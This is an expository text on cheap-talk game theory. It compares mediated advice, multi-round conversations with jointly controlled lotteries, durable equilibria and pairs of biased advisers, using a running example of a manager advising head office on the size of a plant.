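The difference, b(1 − 2b)²/3, is the decision maker's extra expected loss from staying free to disobey. If the decision maker had to follow the mediator's recommendation, the mediator could apply the rule of capped delegation, recommending θ + b up to the ceiling. But a free decision maker would correct that recommendation for the bias, so the rule would fail for the same reason that delegation fails when the decision maker can take it back. The adviser loses even more from this freedom. At b = 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is 0.0400 with the best mediator, 0.0027 under capped delegation and zero under full delegation.

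These formulas hold for a uniformly distributed state. Goltsman and colleagues report that they could extend the bound to distributions with a linear hazard rate, which include the uniform, but did not publish the details.

### Mediators with a bias of their own

The best rule sometimes requires the mediator to give advice they know is poor. In the example with b = 0.2, a mediator who hears that the state is above 0.2 knows that the right size averages 60 million, but must recommend 20 million one time in sixteen. A mediator who wanted the best result for head office would be tempted to recommend 60 million every time. If the manager expected this, the outcome would be the same as with one-shot advice.

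A mediator with the right bias does not need this self-restraint. Ivanov's *Communication via a strategic mediator* (2010) studies mediators who pursue their own interests. According to Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a study of government hierarchies, Ivanov showed that a mediator biased in the opposite direction to the adviser can make communication more informative than direct talk.

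In the same example, suppose the mediator wants a plant 20 million smaller than head office would choose, a bias of −0.2. On hearing that the state is above 0.2, they would like a plant of 40 million on average. The two sizes that head office will build, 20 million and 60 million, are equally far from this, so the mediator is willing to choose between them at random in the required proportions. On hearing that the state is below 0.2, they strictly prefer 20 million. All three parties then act in their own interest, and the loss is 0.0533, as low as with the best neutral mediator. An intermediary who shared the manager's upward bias could not do this, because they would never choose the smaller plant on hearing that the state is above 0.2.

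The arrangement is delicate because the mediator has no positive reason to randomise in exactly the right proportions. The same is true of many equilibria in which a player randomises. Alonso and Rantakari note that Ambrus and colleagues (2013) similarly found that the outcome can be better than with direct talk when a message passes through a chain of people, some of whom randomise.

An intermediary who is useful for communication may be a poor person to delegate through if their bias is opposite to that of the informed person. Liang considers a minister who can deal with an informed junior official only through a senior one. If the senior official's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, the senior will pass on the minister's usual ceiling unchanged, but a senior whose bias is opposite to the junior's will set a lower one. With biases of 0.2 for the junior and −0.2 for the senior,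 the ceiling under Liang's formula is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The minister's loss is then 0.0827, hardly better than deciding without information, compared with 0.0533 if the minister keeps the decision and the senior only passes on advice.

A mediator may also work for the adviser, as an advertising agency does for a seller. In the uniform example this makes no difference, as long as the mediator commits to a rule before anybody knows the state. The adviser's expected loss always exceeds the decision maker's by b², so both would choose the same rule.

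*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2024) studies this kind of mediator when the adviser wants the same thing in every state, like a seller who wants to make a sale whatever the quality of the goods. With direct talk, every message the adviser sends must lead to an equally good result for the adviser, who would otherwise send only the best one. With a mediator, the adviser's average result must be the same in every state, but results can differ between messages.

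This extra freedom is valuable when the adviser would like the decision maker to be more optimistic in some situations and less so in others. In one of Corrao and Dai's examples, a seller wants buyers to think well of a product but suffers if it disappoints them. With direct talk, the best the seller can do is leave buyers either certain that the product is bad or 55 per cent confident that it is good. An agency can instead leave them believing that the chance of the product being good is zero, 75 per cent or 100 per cent, which benefits both the seller and the buyers. Corrao and Dai also found that a mediator can match what the adviser would gain by committing to an information policy only if direct talk already matches it.

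### When no mediator can help

Alonso and Rantakari identified a class of problems in which no mediator can improve on one-shot advice. In the simplest case, the state is again uniform between 0 and 1, but the adviser's preferred action is aθ, where a is a number above 1, so the bias is zero at state 0 and grows with the state. For example, a manager who always wants to spend 20 per cent more than head office has a equal to 1.2.

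An adviser in state 0 now agrees with the decision maker and can be believed. One-shot advice then has an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, which become ever narrower towards 0, so the adviser in state 0 gets the action they want. As with a constant bias, the decision maker's loss depends only on the adviser's loss in state 0. One-shot advice already reduces the adviser's loss there to zero, so a mediator cannot improve on it. The decision maker's expected loss is (a − 1)/[3(4a − 1)].

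This changes the comparison with delegation. When the bias is proportional to the state, the adviser's action under full delegation misses the decision maker's ideal by (a − 1)θ, so the expected loss is (a − 1)²/3. This is smaller than the loss from advice only when a is below 1.25 (an average bias of 0.125). At a = 1.4, where the average bias is 0.2, the loss is 0.0290 with advice and 0.0533 under full delegation. With a constant bias of 0.2, by contrast, full delegation is better than even the best mediator. Delegation can still be better than advice under proportional bias if the decision maker sets a ceiling on the adviser's action. The best ceiling is a/(2a − 1), or 0.78 for a = 1.4, and it reduces the loss to 0.0165.

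An adviser who agrees with the decision maker at one end of the range may still reveal nothing useful, even through a mediator. Alonso and Rantakari also consider an adviser who wants an action halfway between the true state and 1. This adviser agrees with the decision maker in state 1 but wants 0.5 in state 0. The decision maker already chooses 0.5 when the messages convey nothing, which satisfies the adviser in state 0, so no mediator can extract any useful information. The adviser's average bias is 0.25, and a mediator would be valuable if the bias were constant at that level. A decision maker considering a mediator therefore needs to know how the adviser's bias varies with the state as well as how large it is.

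### Experiments with mediated advice

In their working paper *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) report what they describe as the first laboratory comparison of direct and mediated cheap talk. An adviser learned which of two equally likely states, s and t, had occurred, and a decision maker then chose one of three actions. The table gives the adviser's payoff followed by the decision maker's.

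| State | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

Direct talk should convey no information. If messages revealed the state, an adviser in state t would receive 10 by telling the truth but 80 by claiming the state was s. The decision maker should therefore ignore the messages and choose R, which gives each party 95 on average.

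The mediator is a fixed rule that always passes on a report of t but converts a report of s into t half the time. A decision maker who receives "s" can be sure the state is s and should choose L. One who receives "t" should still choose R. An adviser in state t now does best to report truthfully, because that yields 130, while claiming s would yield 105 on average. If everybody plays this way, the decision maker's average payoff rises from 95 to 100 and the adviser's from 95 to 107.5.

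Behaviour moved in the predicted direction. With direct talk, the most common pattern among advisers came to be sending the same message in both states, whereas with the mediator it was sending a different message in each. Whether the messages described the state or recommended an action made no difference to behaviour in the later rounds. The mediator raised payoffs moderately. In the published version, *Mediated talk* (2023), Blume, Lai and Lim again conclude that mediation can help information to pass.

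But the participants fell well short of the full benefit. A substantial share of advisers still sent the same message in both states even when they had a mediator, and decision makers read too much into the messages. Blume and colleagues report that decision makers earned less under both arrangements than they could have expected on their own. In this game, that means less than the average of 95 from ignoring every message and always choosing R. The participants' mistakes therefore lowered decision makers' earnings by more than the 5 points that the mediator should have added.

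*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tests a mediator between two parties who both have private information. Two players divide 100 points, and each privately knows whether they are strong or weak. If they fail to agree, they fight and the total shrinks to 70. Two players of the same strength then receive 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one takes all 70. In one treatment, the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent the messages confidentially to a computer, which either recommended a division or refused to mediate, and a refusal led to a fight. The computer followed the rule that is, in theory, best for avoiding fights, and this rule was displayed throughout.

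There were 12 sessions with 12 participants each. Half the sessions gave each player a one-in-two chance of being strong, and the other half a one-in-three chance. The table compares the results with the theoretical prediction for the mediator.

| Chance of being strong | Weak players admitting weakness: direct | Weak players admitting weakness: mediated | Peaceful outcomes: direct | Peaceful outcomes: mediated | Peaceful outcomes: predicted with mediator |
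|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 64% | 49% | 46% | 77.8% |

The mediator made weak players much more honest but did not make peace more frequent. When participants played the mediator, with no fixed rule to follow, peace was even less frequent, at 50 and 40 per cent.

This is partly because many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer refuse mediation more often. When the chance of being strong was one in two, strong players also rejected many recommendations. The computer sometimes offered an equal split without revealing whether the opponent was strong or weak. If everybody is truthful, a strong player who receives this offer faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7. Fighting then yields (4/7) × 35 + (3/7) × 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting the offer. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, the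 opponent is more likely to be weak and fighting becomes the better choice. Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of these offers. Casella and colleagues add that the rule has many other, less peaceful equilibria, and that participants' departures from their best choices reduced their individual payoffs very little.

A small amount of lying should do less damage in the standard model of advice than in the conflict experiment, because the decision maker can adjust the action slightly when the recommendations become slightly less reliable. A player in the experiment must either accept the offer or fight.

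## A conversation of several rounds

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that a longer conversation can help two parties who lack a mediator they both trust, even though the decision maker has nothing to tell the adviser and the adviser could fit several messages into one. In their arrangement, the two parties first hold a meeting at which both speak, and the adviser then sends a written report. In almost all the cases they studied, this arrangement has an equilibrium that is better for both parties on average than any equilibrium of one-shot advice.

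The decision maker's message at the meeting is random and carries no information. Together with the adviser's message, it produces a lottery that determines whether the conversation continues.

### A lottery that neither side controls

Suppose the manager and head office each say "red" or "blue" at the same moment. If the words match, the conversation stops, and if they differ, it continues. If head office picks its word at random with equal chances, the words match half the time whichever word the manager says, and the same is true the other way round. Neither party can change the odds alone, so neither has a reason to stop picking at random. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

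The two parties must speak at the same time. A manager who heard head office's word first could choose whether to match it. The arrangement therefore needs a meeting, or something equivalent, and would not work as an exchange of letters.

If each party has more words to choose from, the lottery can produce other probabilities. In Wolitzky's version, each party names a number from 0 to 99 and they keep the last two digits of the sum, with every result from 00 to 99 equally likely. To stop the conversation with probability 4/9, the parties could each name a number from 0 to 8, divide the sum by 9, and stop if the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A public coin or spinner that both parties trusted would work equally well, but the lottery makes it unnecessary.

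Wolitzky traces the device to work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in the 1960s. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) used it in a general theory of conversations between one informed and one less informed party. They found that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, and they characterised every payoff that such conversations can produce. They also showed that conversations that simply alternate between a message from the adviser and a lottery held by the two parties can produce all of these payoffs. Their theory covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not strictly apply to the uniform example, and Wolitzky notes that it is hard to use outside simple cases.

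### A worked example with a bias of 0.1

Suppose the manager wants to spend 10 million more than head office would, so b = 0.1. The manager first says whether the right size is above or below 20 million. If it is below, head office builds for 10 million. If it is above, the lottery decides whether the conversation continues. It stops with probability 4/9, and head office builds for 60 million, the midpoint of the remaining range. It continues with probability 5/9, and the manager says whether the right size is above or below 40 million. Head office then builds for 70 million if it is above and 30 million if it is below.

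The last step works like one-shot advice over the range from 20 to 100 million. If the right size is 40 million, the manager wants 50 million, which is halfway between 30 and 70 million.

The first step depends on the lottery. A manager who knows that the right size is 20 million wants 30 million. Saying "below" leads to 10 million, which is 0.2 from what the manager wants on the scale from 0 to 1, for a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 60 million with probability 4/9, which is 0.3 away, and otherwise to the 30 million the manager wants. The expected loss is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, so this manager is indifferent between the two. Managers who want a smaller plant prefer "below", and those who want a larger one prefer "above".

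This boundary would not hold without the lottery. If the conversation always continued, a manager at 20 million would say "above" and get 30 million for certain. If it always stopped, the manager would say "below", because 10 million is closer than 60 million to the 30 million they want. The risk of an early stop discourages exaggeration, and Wolitzky explains that it does so most for advisers in the lowest states, because a high action would hurt them most.

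To find head office's expected loss, consider the two outcomes of the lottery separately. If the lottery says stop, the manager's statements divide the range at 0.2, and the loss is (0.2³ + 0.8³)/12 = 0.0433. If it says continue, they divide the range at 0.2 and 0.4, and the loss is (0.2³ + 0.2³ + 0.6³)/12 = 0.0193. Weighting these gives

expected loss = (4/9) × 0.0433 + (5/9) × 0.0193 = 0.0300.

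One-shot advice has a loss of 0.0308, and the lowest loss that any mediator could achieve is 0.0300. The conversation also achieves 0.0300 because it meets the condition for the best mediation, which is that an adviser in state 0 is certain to get the action it wants, 0.1.

For small biases, Goltsman and colleagues put the first boundaries at 2b, 8b, 18b and so on, and the lottery affects only the states above the last of these. With b = 0.05, the manager first says whether the state is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.4, or above 0.4. If it is above 0.4, the conversation stops with probability 5/8, and otherwise the manager says whether the state is above 0.6. The loss is 0.0158, again equal to the best mediator's. At biases such as 1/8 and 1/18, one-shot advice reaches the limit, so a second round adds nothing.

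### Why the method stops matching a mediator at 1/8

Goltsman and colleagues proved that when the adviser's bias b is below 1/2, a conversation with a finite number of rounds can match the best mediator only if b is at most 1/8. To match the mediator, the conversation must always lead to action b when the state is 0. They showed that this action must then be taken in exactly the states from 0 to 2b, because the decision maker will choose b only if those states average b.

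An adviser who sees a state just below 2b wants an action of about 3b but gets b, which misses by about 2b. This adviser could instead talk as if the state were higher. The decision maker would then conclude that the state is above 2b and choose an action of at least 2b. The adviser can always steer the conversation so that the action is no higher than (1 + 2b)/2, the average of the states above 2b. An action of 2b would miss what the adviser wants by about b, and an action of (1 + 2b)/2 would miss it by about the difference between 1/2 and 2b. If b is above 1/8, both misses are smaller than 2b, so the adviser would exaggerate and the arrangement would fail.

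A mediator avoids the problem by keeping the lottery secret. In the earlier example with b = 0.2, head office cannot tell whether a recommendation of 20 million comes from a low report or from the mediator's lottery. In a conversation, both parties see the lottery's outcome, so head office always knows whether the manager reported a low state.

The proof covers only conversations with a fixed maximum length. Goltsman and colleagues expected the result to hold without that limit, but could not rule out that some conversation with no maximum length does as well as the mediator.

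### Separating the extremes from the middle

For larger biases, Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of equilibrium, in which the adviser first says whether the state is moderate or extreme. It is called non-monotonic because the adviser sends the same first message in very low and very high states, and a different one in the states between.

If the adviser says "moderate", the conversation ends and the decision maker chooses the midpoint of the middle range. If the adviser says "extreme", a lottery determines whether the adviser gets to say which extreme it is or the conversation stops there and the decision maker has to choose without knowing.

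When b = 0.25, one-shot advice conveys nothing. In a nearly optimal equilibrium of this kind, the middle range runs from about 0.08 to 0.97. If the adviser says "moderate", the decision maker chooses 0.52. If the adviser says "extreme", the conversation stops with probability 0.56 and the decision maker chooses 0.31. If it continues, the adviser says which extreme it is, and the decision maker chooses 0.04 or 0.98.

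An adviser in state 0.08 wants 0.33. If they say "moderate", they get 0.52, which is too high. If they say "extreme", they get either 0.31, which is close to what they want, or 0.04, which is much too low. An adviser in state 0.97 wants 1.22, which is more than the decision maker will ever choose, and must weigh 0.52 against a gamble between 0.31 and 0.98. The odds are chosen so that an adviser in either state is indifferent between the two messages. The state is extreme only about 11 per cent of the time, yet the expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0697.

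This kind of equilibrium disappears when b exceeds 1/√8, or about 0.354. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Straight Talk*. As the bias approaches this value, the middle range spreads until it covers nearly everything, and the action after "moderate" tends to 1/2. For advisers at both ends to remain indifferent, the probability of stopping must then approach 4b²/(1 − 4b²). This equals 1 when b = 1/√8, so the conversation always stops before the adviser can say which extreme it is.

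The table compares the best known two-round equilibrium with the other arrangements. The losses for biases of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 come from numerically solving the indifference conditions for the second kind of equilibrium.

| Bias b | One-shot advice | Two-round conversation | Best mediator | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
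| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | none known | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Conversation matches the best mediator only at small biases, where both do much worse than delegation. At b = 0.2 it improves on one-shot advice about half as much as the best mediator does, and at b = 0.3 about a third as much. Conversation does better than full delegation when the bias exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the best mediator and 0.289 for one-shot advice.

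### More than two rounds

Chen and colleagues asked whether even longer conversations would do better when the adviser's bias is between 1/8 and 1/√8. They studied what they call straight talk, in which one of the adviser's two possible messages in each round always ends the conversation, as does one of the two outcomes of each lottery. Both of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria have this form.

In a three-round example with b = 0.25, the adviser first says "moderate" if the state lies between 0.078 and 0.97, and "extreme" otherwise. After "extreme", if the first lottery allows the conversation to continue, the adviser says whether the state is between 0.97 and 0.99. If it is not, and a second lottery allows it, the adviser says whether the state is below 0.078 or above 0.99. The third round helps because advisers near 0.97 can no longer pass for those above 0.99, so more of them say "moderate".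 This raises the action that follows "moderate", which makes more advisers in low states willing to say "extreme". The bottom range becomes wider, and the action for an adviser in state 0, which was too low, moves closer to the one they want.

Every additional round reduces the loss further, but even an unlimited number of rounds reduces it by no more than about 0.00003 compared with two rounds. Unlimited conversation can matter more in other problems. Chen and colleagues cite a 1990 example by Françoise Forges, set in a job market, in which it achieves something that no finite conversation comes close to.

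Their result also shows that two rounds are enough to do as well as possible when the bias is below 1/8, while with a larger bias there is always something to gain from another round. Closer interests therefore do not necessarily make longer conversations more useful.

Chen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that Krishna and Morgan's second equilibrium is the best possible with two rounds at these biases. They also give examples of informative conversations that are not straight talk, and have not ruled out that longer conversations of that kind could do better. Wolitzky wrote in 2024 that no one yet knew the best conversation for biases above 1/8, or whether any conversation can be informative above 1/√8.

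### Promising to stop asking

In the example with b = 0.1, suppose the manager has said "above" and the lottery ends the conversation. Head office now has to build for 60 million, with an expected loss of 0.0533. Asking whether the right size is above 40 million would reduce the expected loss to 0.0233 if the manager answered as they would have if the lottery had let the conversation continue. But if the manager expects head office to ask whatever the lottery's result, the lottery no longer deters exaggeration, and a manager who knows the right size is 20 million will say "above".

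Formally, head office has no reason to ask once the lottery result is "stop", because the two parties then switch to the uninformative equilibrium. That switch is less convincing than usual, because the same two people would have understood each other if the lottery had gone differently.

One-shot advice has the same weakness. An interval of states can be divided again if it is wider than 4b, and the top interval in any equilibrium with two or more intervals always is. At b = 0.1, a head office that has heard "above 30 million" could ask whether the right size is above 45 million, and would then build for 37.5 or 72.5 million. A manager who knows the right size is 30 million wants 40 million, and if they foresee the second question, they will say "above" to get 37.5 million rather than the 15 million that follows "below". The figures for one-shot advice therefore also assume that the decision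 maker will not ask again.

In *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, Baliga and Sjöström (2006) studied decision makers who cannot make this promise. They assume the decision maker believes a claim if it would benefit the adviser when true but not when false. They call an equilibrium durable if the decision maker never has a reason to come back for more information. One of their examples has three equally likely states and four actions. The table gives the adviser's payoff followed by the decision maker's.

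| State | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

With a single message, the adviser can credibly say whether the state is 3. The decision maker then chooses C if it is and D if it isn't, for an average payoff of 3.67. In state 3, the adviser has no reason to lie, because D would give them −1 instead of 1.

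After hearing "not 3", the decision maker wants to know whether the state is 1 or 2, and the adviser is glad to say, because both would gain. But an adviser in state 3 who foresees this question will also say "not 3", then name either of the other states and receive a payoff of 3. The first answer is therefore no longer reliable. In the only durable equilibrium, the adviser reveals nothing and the decision maker chooses C, for a payoff of 3. The adviser is also worse off, with an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.67.

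Further questions can also help. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, the adviser could reveal each of four states exactly, but in three of them would gain by saying only that the state is one of those three. This evasion fails if the decision maker can keep asking. In two of the three states, the adviser would then narrow the claim to those two, which leads to an action the adviser likes even more. In the fourth state, the adviser would like that action most of all and would therefore make the same evasive claim, so the decision maker has no reason to believe it. The equilibrium with exact reports survives, and the decision maker receives 5, compared with an average of 2 in the game's other equilibrium.

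Whether a decision maker should want to be able to ask again therefore depends on the problem. In Krishna and Morgan's lottery they should not, but a promise to stop asking is as hard to keep as a promise not to check messages on a noisy channel. It helps if something outside the decision maker's control can end the talk, such as an interruption that may call either party away.

### When the decision maker knows something too

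The decision maker in these models has no information to contribute, but in practice head office may have its own forecast of demand. Ying Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, found that sharing this information with the manager before asking for a report seldom works.

In her model, the decision maker privately sees a high or low signal that is correlated with the state. If the decision maker could truthfully reveal it, the adviser's report would work like ordinary one-shot advice, with beliefs adjusted for the signal. But under fairly mild conditions, the decision maker would prefer the adviser to believe the signal was high, whichever it was. A decision maker who expects high states reads every message as pointing to a higher state and acts accordingly. That is closer to what an upwardly biased adviser wants, so the adviser has less need to exaggerate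 and can report more precisely. Because the decision maker would claim a high signal either way, the adviser cannot believe the claim.

Chen gives an example in which the decision maker gains by revealing part of the signal, but it requires restrictive conditions. She concludes that organisations have a reason to let information flow from the bottom up, because managers who pass their own ideas down first may not get better reports. According to the description of Penn State's *Collaborative Research*, a research project on conversation, back-and-forth exchanges likewise bring no gain in many circumstances, even if the decision maker is informed.

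If the decision maker keeps the signal private, the adviser cannot be sure which action a message will lead to. This uncertainty is a risk for the adviser, much like Krishna and Morgan's lottery, and Chen found equilibria in which the adviser again says whether the state is extreme or moderate. Advisers in extreme states can guess the decision maker's signal with some confidence, so they are willing to send a message that leads to a very high or very low action depending on that signal. Advisers in moderate states are less sure of the signal and prefer the message that leads to a moderate action.

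Having some information does not always make the decision maker better off. Chen cites a 2008 paper by Ernest Lai in which the decision maker is an "amateur" who can tell only whether the state is above or below a privately known cutoff. The adviser may respond to the amateur's knowledge by being less helpful, which can cancel out the benefit of having that knowledge. Chen reports a similar result in her own model.

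## Two advisers on a single question

A decision maker with one adviser has nothing to check the advice against. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second adviser to the standard model. Both advisers know the state exactly, and the second hears the first's advice before speaking. If both want higher actions than the decision maker does, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. If one wants higher actions and the other wants lower ones, consulting both helps, and letting the first adviser reply to the second can reveal the state exactly.

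Krishna and Morgan (1999), in an earlier version of *A Model of Expertise*, point out that a second adviser would help in either case if neither adviser knew about the other. Suppose head office asks both the manager, whose bias is 0.1, and a sales director, whose bias is 0.2. The manager says whether the right size is above or below 30 million, and the sales director says whether it is above or below 10 million. Head office learns which of three ranges contains the right size, and its loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0293. But if the advisers know about each other, each will allow for what the other is going to say.

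### Biases in the same direction

Suppose both advisers want higher actions and their reports divide the range of states into intervals, as with one adviser. If both strictly preferred the higher of the two neighbouring actions at a boundary between intervals, the first could report a state just below the boundary as just above it, and the second would not want to correct this. The boundary then could not be part of an equilibrium. At least one adviser must therefore find the lower action at least as good there, and if the more biased adviser does, so does the less biased one.

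With a single adviser, indifference at the boundary made each interval exactly 4b wider than the one below. With two advisers, each interval must be at least 4b wider, where b is the smaller of the two biases. The less biased adviser alone can produce intervals that widen by exactly 4b, which keeps them as equal as possible, so the other adviser cannot improve on them.

An example from the 1999 version has biases of 1/40 for the first adviser and 1/9 for the second. In one equilibrium the boundaries are at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. The first adviser is indifferent at the middle boundary and the second at the highest. At 1/180 the first adviser would strictly prefer the lower action, and so would like to claim that the state is below 1/180 even when it is slightly above. The second adviser prevents this because they would respond to the false claim with a message that leads to the third action,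 which is much too high for the first.

The second adviser therefore supports a boundary that the first could not support alone. But the loss with both advisers is 0.0251, while the first adviser alone could report four intervals with widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.0083. Krishna and Morgan add that everybody, including the more biased adviser, would agree beforehand to leave that adviser out, because vagueness hurts everybody, as it does with a single adviser.

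### Biases in opposite directions

Suppose the second adviser is a finance director who wants to spend 10 million less than head office would, a bias of −0.1. The manager speaks first. If the right size is at least 20 million, the manager names it. The finance director then either confirms that figure or objects and names another that is at least 20 million lower, and head office builds the size the finance director confirms or names. If the right size is below 20 million, the manager says only that it is below 20 million, and head office builds for 10 million.

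If the right size is 50 million, the finance director wants 40 million. When the manager says 50, the finance director can confirm or object and name 30. Either way the plant is 10 million away from the size they want, so they are indifferent and willing to confirm. If the manager says 55, confirming would miss the finance director's preferred size by 15 million, but objecting and naming 35 would miss it by only 5 million. The finance director therefore objects, and the manager, who wanted 60 million, gets 35 instead of 50. If the manager exaggerates more, the finance director can name exactly 40. The manager therefore does best to tell the truth.

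The scheme breaks down below 20 million because the finance director cannot name a figure 20 million lower, as head office cannot build a plant of negative size. Any smaller reduction would tempt the director to object to true reports as well. Head office therefore learns the exact state when it is above 0.2, and otherwise learns only that it is below 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007.

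With biases of b and −b, the loss in this equilibrium is 2b³/3. Capped delegation to one of the advisers has a loss of b² − 4b³/3, which is higher by b²(1 − 2b). Two opposed advisers can therefore beat capped delegation at every b below 1/2, which no form of talk with one adviser can do. In the table, b is the size of both biases in the column for opposite biases and the smaller of the two in the column for biases in the same direction.

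| Bias b | Two advisers, same direction | Two advisers, opposite directions | Full delegation to one | Capped delegation to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0007 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0053 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0180 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0427 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Advisers with biases of 0.3 and 0.4 reveal part of the range exactly when consulted together, though neither would reveal anything alone. Krishna and Morgan stress this possibility, but they also found that two extremists reveal nothing, whether the decision maker consults them separately or together, and that an extremist who speaks last adds nothing. In the scheme above, the finance director's objections stop working when the director's bias reaches −0.5, because no figure is then low enough to deter the manager. The manager's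 bias could be far larger without affecting the result, so a decision maker should hear the more extreme adviser first.

### Rebuttal

When the right size is small, head office can choose a much larger size but not a much smaller one, so understatement is easy to deter and exaggeration is hard. A third speech allows the advisers to swap roles according to the state.

With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, the exchange can work as follows. If the right size is 80 million or more, the manager names it, and the finance director can object as before. If it is lower, the manager says only "below 80" and the finance director names the figure. The manager may then accept this figure or rebut it with one at least 20 million higher. Head office builds the size the manager accepted or named.

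Suppose the right size for the plant is 10 million, but the finance director says 5 million. The manager wants 20 million. Accepting the finance director's figure would leave the plant 15 million below that, while a rebuttal of 25 million would put it only 5 million above, so the manager rebuts. The finance director ends up with a plant of 25 million, when telling the truth would have led to one of 10 million.

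The manager might also say "below 80" when the right size is 90 million, hoping to get the last word. To prevent this, the finance director can reply that the claim is false, in which case head office builds for 80 million and the debate ends. The manager then gets less than by being honest, and the finance director does not want to reply this way when the right size really is below 80 million. Head office therefore learns the right size exactly, and its loss is zero. The same scheme works for any opposite biases of equal size up to 0.25.

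### Reports made at the same time

If the advisers report simultaneously or in private, even advisers with the same bias can reveal everything. Suppose the manager and the sales director both want a larger plant, and head office acts on the lower of their two reports. If one tells the truth, the other cannot gain by lying, because head office would ignore a higher report and a lower one would make the plant smaller. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium, however large the biases.

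The rule fails if the advisers speak in turn, because the second can match a slight exaggeration by the first, and both then get a larger plant. A second adviser who has heard the first report is therefore useless, but separate reports make exact information possible.

With opposite biases, the lower-report rule would give the finance director control. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that simultaneous reports can still reveal the state if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the range. Suppose the biases are 0.1 and −0.1, the manager says 50 million and the finance director says 45 million. Head office cannot tell whether the manager has exaggerated or the finance director has understated, but building for 25 million would punish either lie. A manager who knew that the right size was 45 million would rather have 45 than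 25, and a finance director who knew that it was 50 million would rather have 50 than 25. When the biases are too large relative to the range, no action is bad enough for both advisers after some pairs of reports.

### What happens when advisers make mistakes

In the theory, head office builds for 25 million after hearing 50 and 45 because it believes that 25 is the right size, even though two people who know the answer have both given much higher figures. An equilibrium permits this belief because the two reports always agree when everybody plays as prescribed, so it doesn't determine what head office should believe when they differ. Battaglini calls such beliefs ad hoc and considers the equilibria implausible.

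To test them, he supposed that each adviser has a small chance of unknowingly observing a random number instead of the state. Even honest advisers then sometimes disagree, and head office has to interpret their disagreements by the ordinary rules of probability. If honest and equally reliable advisers say 50 and 45, one of them is almost certainly wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one. Head office's best response is a plant of about 47.5 million. A manager who knows that the right size is 45 can therefore raise the plant to 47.5 by saying 50, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Making the errors rarer does not help, because head office must still choose a size about halfway between the reports whenever they disagree.

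Battaglini proved that, on a question with a single dimension, no fully revealing equilibrium with truthful reports survives such errors, whatever the biases and the size of the range. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium survives, even if the advisers report in code. Questions with several dimensions are different. The same criticism applies to the objections and rebuttals in the sequential schemes. They never occur if nobody makes mistakes, so head office can respond to them however the scheme requires.

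### Dividing the answer between the advisers

These results rule out exact revelation, but Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, showed that two advisers who make occasional errors can come very close to it. In their scheme, each adviser supplies half of a code. Neither half is much use alone, but any half from one adviser combined with any half from the other identifies a small part of the range. The reports therefore cannot contradict each other, and head office never has to choose a belief arbitrarily.

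Suppose the manager and another adviser each have a bias of 0.05, in either direction. The range is divided into 25 cells of 4 million each, grouped into five blocks of five. The manager reports the correct cell's position within its block, from 1 to 5. The other adviser adds the block's number to that position, subtracts 1, subtracts another 5 if the result is above 5, and reports the answer.

If the right size is 50 million, it is in the third cell of the third block. The manager reports 3 and the other adviser reports 5. Head office works out from the two reports that the size is in the third block and builds for 50 million, the middle of the cell. If the manager reports 2 instead, head office concludes that the size is in the second cell of the fourth block and builds for 66 million. A manager who wants 55 million prefers 50 million to 66 million. The manager's other possible lies would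 lead to 18, 34 or 82 million, and lies by the other adviser would lead to 10, 30, 70 or 90 million.

The second number has to mix block and position, because if the other adviser reported only the block, the manager could raise the plant by 4 million by naming the next position. Under the mixed code, cells that share a number are at least 16 million apart, so an adviser who lies alone always overshoots.

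The loss is 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 under full delegation. Smaller biases allow more and finer cells, and the loss approaches zero as the range grows relative to the biases. With equal cells in the uniform example, the code works only for biases up to 1/16, so it does not work at b = 0.1. Ambrus and Lu conclude that consulting two advisers is strictly better than delegating to either when the range is large enough and errors are small.

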